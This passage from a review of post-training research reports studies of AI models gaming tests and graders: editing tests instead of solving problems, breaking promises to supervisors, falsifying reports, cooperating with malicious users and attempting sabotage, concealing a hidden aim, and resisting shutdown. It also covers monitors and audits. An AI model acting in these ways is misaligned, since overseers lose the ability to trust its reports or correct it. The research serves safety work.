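In the smaller model, switching off the style features removed over half of the improvement, while switching off the alignment features removed about 1%. In the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the adapter had learned to treat presentation as a proxy for quality, which they call "style-hacking". The last row of the table weakens this conclusion for the larger model. An adapter trained without access to style features reached nearly the same loss, so relying on style was not necessary to fit the data.

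The adapter is also an imperfect stand-in for ordinary preference training, because it badly damaged the models' writing. The 9B model's win rate in a standard comparison against another model's answers fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 76% to zero, whereas a 9B model trained in the usual way with the same loss scored 78%. So the two methods must have lowered the loss in quite different ways. The feature labels agreed only moderately with human annotations, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from an AI judge. The results fit the earlier evidence about length and favourite words, but they do not measure how much ordinary preference training depends on style.

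### Drawing out behaviour and creating it

Qi and colleagues found that base models could already complete refusals. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, ask more generally when post-training draws out existing behaviour and when it creates something new. They treat the RLHF objective as a form of free energy, a quantity from physics, with reward as negative energy. The formula for the ideal policy stays the same, and it gives the following relation between two answers $a$ and $b$:

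$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

To overtake a common answer, a rare one needs a reward high enough to make up for its lower initial probability. If it starts out a thousand times less likely, its reward must be $6.9\beta$ higher. That is 6.9 points when $\beta = 1$, but only 0.14 points at OpenAI's $\beta$ of 0.02. A behaviour that few people had noticed can therefore become standard after training and look like a new ability.

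Since almost every string has some probability under the base model, Li and Liu ask not whether a behaviour was possible before training but whether it was in the model's "accessible support", meaning the behaviours that the model can produce in practice with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. They distinguish four cases:

- If the base model already behaves in the desired way fairly often, training makes the behaviour more reliable.
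- If a complete good answer is rare but turns up in repeated sampling, training can make it common.
- Some behaviours require a series of unlikely steps. Five independent steps that each succeed 1% of the time succeed together once in ten billion attempts, so a reward for the final result has nothing to reinforce. Search, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools can bring such behaviours within reach.
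- If the base model gives a behaviour no probability at all, neither examples nor rewards help unless new information comes from elsewhere.

In the first two cases training brings out behaviour the model already has, and in the others something has to extend what the model can do. The distinction does not depend on the training method. A model can acquire a new ability by imitating a stronger model's answers, and reinforcement learning may only make an old ability more common. Li and Liu consider the objection that reinforcement learning has found solutions that nobody demonstrated. They accept that it can contribute to new abilities, but attribute these to its combination with search, feedback and tools, not to the reward alone.

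The paper reports no experiments and gives no unique way to measure accessible support. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers will probably be missed in a hundred samples but found in a million, so whether it counts as accessible depends on how many samples are drawn. The account also explains little about how training on one answer affects others. For example, DPO can make an answer common even if it appeared in no preference pair. Sampling a base model many times can show that it already produces a behaviour, but not whether training will make that behaviour more common.

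### Following the grader

Two models can also behave the same way for different reasons. Suppose a grader, the automated process that scores answers during training, rewards honesty. A model that does what its developers intend will be honest, and so will a model that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls the second tendency "reward-seeking". The paper studies four checkpoints from a run in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the abilities of its reasoning model o3, without safety training.

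Their method changes a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and measures how its behaviour responds. Simply stating the grader's preference in a prompt could fail, because the model might disbelieve it or suspect a test. Instead, the team fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one way of building lists in Python and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Both ways are correct. If $R$ is the share of a copy's programs that use the first way, the measure of reward-seeking is

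$$R(\text{grader prefers it, users do not}) - R(\text{users prefer it, grader does not})$$

which is positive if the model sides with the grader. For averages over many tasks, the team used the difference in log-odds instead. Setting the two parties against each other is essential. When earlier documents described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the others shared it.

The team first tried the method on three models, each of which it had trained to please a different party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). The method identified the right party in most comparisons. But on three of the four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model.

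The o3 experiment used three points of coding style and added two more parties, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, o3's tendency to side with the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any document. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and smaller or uncertain on the other two.

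The researchers then tested honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The test required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete a programming task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
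|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the grader's supposed preference multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern. The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before it had seen any documents, so the evidence for reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies.

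### Repair in chat but not in agent tasks

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks, and the model had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On the choice between ways of building lists, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the cheating one. For Kimi K2.5, another open model Redwood had trained in this way, it rose only from 2 to 15.

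*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) examines whether later training on human feedback can repair the effects of learning to cheat. The researchers trained a model on programming environments that Anthropic had used for real models. The model learned to cheat in them and also began to behave badly elsewhere, for example by cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage.

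The team then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved in agent tasks, where a model takes actions such as running commands and editing files. Using more varied prompts during RLHF was one of several measures that worked.

The goblins in OpenAI's models seem to have spread from one personality to the others, but here the good conduct in chats did not carry over to agent tasks. The RLHF objective allows both outcomes because it rewards and penalises only answers to the training prompts.

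### Real training and artificial set-ups

One objection to both studies is that their results depend on artificial conditions. Anthropic's researchers gave their model information about ways to cheat before it began training. The documents in the o3 study described situations much like the promise test, and the team revised them and the training procedure extensively before the method worked reliably. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed more than the intended belief. The o3 results come from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that a released model would receive. The dispute over the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how much such details can matter.

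The objection casts more doubt on the size of the effects than on the trend. The early and late o3 checkpoints went through the same procedure, so a flaw in the documents would explain the trend only if it affected the late checkpoint more. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints learn the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason for longer, and concluded that neither possibility adequately explained the results.

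Models also show signs of attending to graders when nobody has changed their beliefs. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The prompts in these episodes did not mention grading, and neither did anything the model wrote. However, being aware of a grader is much weaker than seeking reward, and it does not show that the model would break a promise to please a grader.

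### What good conduct in a test can establish

A good test result is direct evidence of how a model behaves under the test's conditions. If a model completes 300 randomly chosen tasks without misbehaving, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on less than about 1% of tasks of that kind. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of tasks. The chat tests in Anthropic's study correctly showed how the model behaved in chats, but they were a poor guide to its behaviour as an agent.

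Good behaviour is much weaker evidence of what the model has learned. If a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions would each pass a test 99% of the time, no number of passes makes either explanation more likely. To tell them apart, researchers need situations where the two would act differently, but a capable model may recognise such a situation as a test. In one transcript from the o3 study, the model reasoned that it should choose the users' preference because graders would reward that choice.

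Further training has a similar weakness. If developers penalise a reward-seeking model for lying, it may become more honest in general, or only where it expects a grader to check. Both changes earn the same reward during training.

In principle, researchers could tell the two apart by looking inside the model, which is how Lee and colleagues found that the weights behind toxic words had survived DPO. But to find those weights, they needed a classifier trained on half a million comments that people had already labelled. A similar classifier for reward-seeking would need examples from models already known to be reward-seeking, and the clearest examples so far come from models that researchers trained to be that way.

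## Predicting and controlling the result

Developers can't yet read a model's aims from its weights, but they can examine the preference data and the reward before training and try to forecast how these will affect the model. Some of these forecasts have been accurate, but most cover only behaviours that somebody has thought to ask about, and few researchers have tested their forecasts by training a chat model.

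### What a preference dataset rewards

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find out what labellers rewarded without guessing in advance. They convert each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder then expresses the difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature, for example as "refuses user's request", based on five pairs in which the feature is strongly active. To check the description, another model applies it to 300 other pairs, and the team drops the feature if the results don't match its activations.

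The last step measures whether labellers liked each feature. If $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ for a pair and $\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers, the researchers fit

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(a + b_j z_j + c\,\ell)$$

A positive $b_j$ means labellers tended to choose answers with the feature, after allowing for length. Across seven datasets, predicting labellers' choices from the features together improved on chance by about two thirds as much as using a reward model did. In one dataset where labellers had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

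The preferences in the datasets often conflicted. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the losing refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance by 14 points. A developer who mixed the two datasets would train on contradictory labels.

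Movva and colleagues then swapped the labels on up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which a refusal had lost to an unsafe answer, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the corrected data. On a safety test where guessing scores 25%, its accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its scores on other skills stayed within the margin of error. Removing examples had less effect in a related check. Arena's users also favoured sexual content, and that preference remained in the data after the team dropped every pair that contained an explicit refusal.

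This is good evidence that a small set of labels can teach a reward model to prefer unsafe answers, but the team did not train a chat model on the corrected rewards. The method is also poorly suited to detecting a preference for answers that are convincing but wrong, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. The researchers left out mathematics and coding questions for this reason.

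A readable feature can mislead too. In one dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of the labellers placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The prompts had little to do with sustainability, so the labellers were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. A reward model trained on their choices might learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant, and we can't tell from the feature list whether it will.

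### A forecast tested by training

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, made forecasts from preference data and then trained a model to check them. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, an open dataset. They worked with features from inside the model rather than embeddings, and grouped the features that tend to be active together.

For each pair $i$, let $u_{i,m}$ measure how much more often feature group $m$ appears in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. The researchers sorted the pairs into clusters by the content of their answers and calculated, for each cluster $B_k$,

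$$\Delta_{k,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B_k}[u_{i,m}] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B_k}[u_{i,m}]$$

The subtraction is needed because chosen answers are often longer and so activate more features of every kind. A large positive value means labels in this cluster favour the feature group more than labels elsewhere do. The team kept only effects with the same sign in both halves of the data.

They then ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. The forecasts explained 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed. A second method, which forecast changes for particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, so training may have had little effect on them.

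The analysis also found many pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request. Bhalla and colleagues therefore expected DPO to weaken the model's safeguards, and the model scored lower on safety tests after training. The prompt-specific method pointed to rarer changes, which also appeared. For example, the model went along with a user's speculative physics and added more links to answers on sensitive topics.

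This is the strongest of the forecasts from preference data, because the model's behavior could have contradicted it. But the 90% figure comes from prompts in the same dataset that supplied the training pairs, so it is weak evidence about new kinds of prompt, where DPO can also make unexpected answers more likely. It also covers only changes that the features can represent, in one model trained on one dataset.

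### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) present Anthropic's method for finding directions in a model's internal state that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. The method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) gives a worked version of the recipe. The researchers write five system prompts that encourage a trait and five that discourage it, and pair each one with 30 questions. This produces 150 internal states of each kind. If $\bar h_+$ and $\bar h_-$ are the averages of the two sets, the direction is

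$$v = \frac{\bar h_+ - \bar h_-}{\|\bar h_+ - \bar h_-\|}$$

To forecast the effect of a dataset, a developer runs its answers $y_i$ through the model, along with the answers $\tilde y_i$ that the model would have given to the same prompts. The forecast is the average difference along the trait's direction:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \tilde y_i)\big)\cdot v$$

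The data should be compared with the model's own answers. Polite customer-service replies lie far along a politeness direction, but training on them will change little if the model is already that polite.

VentureBeat reported that this measure strongly predicted how a model's behaviour shifted after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* also gives the method some support. It found that directions extracted early in pretraining still steered the finished chat model, so a direction measured before post-training can still represent the same trait afterwards.

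*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) ran an independent test, with mixed results, on 20 collections of false statements covering four subjects at five degrees of wrongness. Within a subject, the more wrong a collection was, the further it usually lay along the dishonesty direction (median rank correlation 0.80). But across all 20 collections, position along that direction had a correlation of only 0.05 with the misalignment that training produced. The correlation was higher for the overconfidence direction (0.55) and the manipulativeness direction (0.78).

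The subjects started from different baselines, so no single threshold could identify the harmful collections. Subtracting the position of the model's own answers might have removed some of these differences, but the test used only the plain position of each collection. A developer who looked only at dishonesty, the obvious trait for false statements, would have had almost no warning about which collections were worst.

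Traits can also drift when nothing in the data promotes them. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on neutral data and measured how their preferences for animals changed. The preferences changed irregularly, and initially stronger ones fluctuated more. A fair test of a forecast therefore needs a second training run on neutral data, to show how much the trait would have changed anyway.

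A different kind of check compares the rewards of sampled answers with and without a behaviour, as Shapira and colleagues did for sycophancy. This tests the reward model itself, so it can expose errors it made in generalising from harmless-looking labels. The persona-vector check uses only the text, but it also works for supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward.

There is less evidence that the reward check forecasts well, because Shapira and colleagues tested it mainly on best-of-n selection. Both checks also require someone to name the behaviour first. For example, a developer in early 2025 might well have checked for sycophancy, but nobody would have checked how often a model mentioned goblins.

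### People and language models as forecasters

An expert may not be able to tell what will go wrong by reading the data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested this for supervised fine-tuning in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used automated search to produce 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but each cause one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown. In one example, a model trained on everyday questions and answers began to respond to criticism with repetitive apologies.

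The team showed 64 of these datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each one would cause. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, it had 168 predictions from 21 researchers. Many datasets caused several behaviours, so the team counted any of those behaviours as correct.

| Forecaster | Named the behaviour the search had aimed for | Named any behaviour the dataset caused |
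|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 50% |
| Researchers | 21% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 86% |
| Always answering "resisting shutdown" | 12.5% | about 67% |

The last row reflects the 67% of datasets that made models more likely to resist shutdown. Someone who always answered "more likely", without reading anything, would have done slightly better than the researchers on the more generous measure. Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's 86% also came from this answer, so the first column is the better guide to its ability. The model still did far better than the researchers in that column.

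The team selected datasets whose effects language models predicted poorly, so these figures probably understate how well experts would do with ordinary data. The effects were often small, and some disappeared when the team trained on the same dataset again. But 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models the team tried, as did 53% of the most surprising datasets. The side effects therefore depend largely on the data, so better forecasts should be possible.

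The problem also occurs in commercial training. Ye and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had made the model more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model, and used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

### Traits that pass through scores alone

Reading the training data can't help predict a trait if the text contains no sign of it. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) used training examples that people and language models had screened and that seemed unrelated to the biases under study. The examples still changed the model's preferences much more than ordinary data did.

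In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) showed that a judge can pass on a trait without writing any text. Their "student" models, with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model, given an instruction such as "You love elephants." It scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list. The student never saw the instruction, and the rules for the lists excluded the animal's name.

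The researchers trained each student with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that scores several attempts at a prompt against each other. They then compared it with a student whose judge preferred a different animal. To a first approximation, one training step changes the student's preference $B$ for the judge's animal by

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_c A(c)\,k(c)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A(c)$ is how well attempt $c$ scored relative to the others, and $k(c)$ is how much more likely that attempt becomes when the weights move towards a preference for the animal. As with sycophancy, the covariance determines the direction, but in this case nothing in a highly scored list looks like a preference for elephants. For instance, telling a judge to love an animal shifted its preference among number lists towards larger or smaller numbers, depending on the animal.

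Of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, 17 showed a statistically clear transfer. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. In two combinations, the team removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges disagreed, and the transfer disappeared, which shows that the preference was passed on through the scores.

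The team repeated the experiment with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. In some cases the student became more likely to describe itself in those terms, but its implied choices shifted by at most one percentage point. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or had 8 billion parameters.

These conditions limit the practical risk. A judge in a commercial pipeline usually outputs a verdict or a completed rubric rather than the probability of a text, so its scores may carry less of this hidden information. But the transfer was about as strong in the two combinations where the team kept only the order of the scores, so coarse scores might be enough for transfer.

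A developer could look for such a trait by comparing how the judge and another judge with the opposite trait score samples from the student. Before training, Kim and Choi tried this on 12 combinations with the undesirable traits. No transfer appeared in the three where the scores were least aligned with the student's preferences. In the other nine, the student at first moved in the predicted direction, but by the end of training, two of the six clear effects had gone the opposite way. The forecast was based on the starting model, and the relationship changed as the model was trained.

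### Searching for a hidden aim

An audit of the finished model may still find a problem that forecasts missed. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by giving a model a hidden aim and asking teams to find it.

Researchers first trained a model on invented documents about biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases that were described in the documents but not included in this second stage of training. It had therefore learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, not just a list of separate habits.

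Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the aim. Their methods included searching the data, prompting the model to behave in revealing ways, and examining its features with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not find it.

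The result is encouraging for developers, who have the weights and the data, but less so for outsiders, who usually have the same access as the fourth team. With only one such team, though, we can't tell how much of its failure was due to limited access rather than skill or luck. The task was also easier than a real audit in two respects. The teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents describing the biases. If a model had learned to please its grader through ordinary reinforcement learning, there would be no such documents in the training data.

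### Ways to control the result

Developers usually start with a written specification of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the principles in Constitutional AI. A specification gives labellers, graders and testers a common standard, but it affects the model only through their work. When OpenAI investigated the GPT-4o update, it found that its written guidance had discouraged sycophancy but that it had not tested for it.

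Once a developer suspects that the data will teach an unwanted trait, there are several ways to intervene. Bhalla and colleagues compared four:

- filter out the examples, or parts of them, that teach the trait;
- subtract a measure of the trait from the reward;
- steer the model's internal state towards the trait during training, so that the weights have less reason to change;
- tell the model during training to show the trait, then remove the instruction, a method called inoculation prompting.

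Subtracting too much from the reward can overcorrect a bias. Suppose a plain answer is worth 0.2 points more than a bulleted one, but the reward model adds 0.3 points for bullets. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the bulleted answer by 2.7. Subtracting 0.3 points for bullets changes the multiplier to 0.14, which reflects the real difference in quality. Subtracting 0.6 changes it to 0.007, and the model would almost stop using bullets.

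To test the methods, the team rewrote 5% of the training data to teach traits such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. All four methods reduced the traits considerably, but filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness. Token filtering and changes to the reward worked best for habits that a few tokens can reveal, such as bold text and emoji. These results apply only when the developer already knows which trait to remove.

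Anthropic also proposed steering during training. InfoQ (2025) explains that the model no longer has to change its personality to fit the data, because the developers supply the change themselves. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that this only partly worked on data chosen to teach a trait strongly. Without steering, such data raised the trait's frequency from 4–34% to 89–100%. Steering left the model's answers coherent and usually improved its safety scores, but one model trained on sycophantic data was an exception. Each result comes from a single run.

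Developers can also intervene after training, by adding instructions to the system prompt or by steering the model while it answers. These changes are quick to make and easy to reverse, but they work only where developers apply them, as with OpenAI's instruction about goblins in Codex.

Release tests are the last check before the public uses a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI thus kept the promise it made after the GPT-4o update to stop a release if tests found problems with the model's behaviour.

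Tests are much worse at catching rare failures. If a model fails badly in one conversation in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 representative conversations for a 95% chance of seeing such a failure at least once. If 500 million users each had one conversation a week, the same model would fail about 5,000 times a week.

A release test also comes too late to prevent any harm that an agent able to run commands or use the internet may do while its developers are still training or testing it. OpenAI has proposed that safety cases should precede frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways.

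Before a run, however, developers have no finished model to test, so they must predict its behaviour from forecasts and earlier models. The forecasts described above are not yet reliable enough for a safety case for training to rest on a claim that the model will behave well. The case would have to rest mostly on measures that limit what the model can do if it behaves badly, such as isolated computers, restricted permissions and monitoring.

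### Is it enough to measure and correct?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a post on X in May 2024 that AI will become safe the way aircraft did. He wrote that nobody in 1925 could have worked out how to make long-distance passenger jets safe, because the turbojet did not exist yet. Jets became safe through decades of careful engineering and repeated refinement, without any special recipe for safety.

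Much of the history of RLHF fits this view. OpenAI has repeatedly corrected faults that it had not predicted. It reduced the drop in InstructGPT's scores on public tests by mixing in pretraining text, withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, and traced the goblins to a particular reward.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, took the opposite position in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He accepts that people can probably fix problems they can see and have more than one chance to solve, so he expects the worst outcomes to come from problems that stay hidden or leave no second chance. He regards RLHF as especially risky because it rewards answers that look good to people, and hiding a problem is one way to look good.

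In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, human judges approved more wrong answers after RLHF. When Anthropic's researchers used RLHF to repair a model that had learned to cheat, its behaviour improved in chats but not in agent tasks.

The best reply for LeCun's side is that if developers had to prove a model would behave well before training it, they could not collect the evidence for that proof, which comes only from trial and error. Bhalla and colleagues had to train the model and compare the results with their forecasts to show that the forecasts were accurate. Marks and colleagues learned which kinds of access help auditors by building a model with a hidden aim. Hidden faults are also a reason to improve the measurements, and developers can practise on faults they have planted themselves.

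Wentworth's side can answer that the comparison with aircraft leaves out how training can hide faults. A crash is obvious, and fixing its cause does not make the next fault harder to see. Training a model against the faults that tests reveal may remove them, or it may select for a model that shows them only outside the tests. The planted aim was also harmless, and the auditors knew there was something to look for. Small experiments can teach the same lessons at little risk, so the need for trial and error does not justify running the trials on the most capable systems.

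The disagreement is therefore partly about whether serious faults will first appear in a mild form. If they usually do, as flattery did, developers can correct them in time, and delaying each run until someone makes a safety case would do more harm than good. If some of them first appear in a capable agent with access to real systems, a single failure could do damage that withdrawing the model would not undo.
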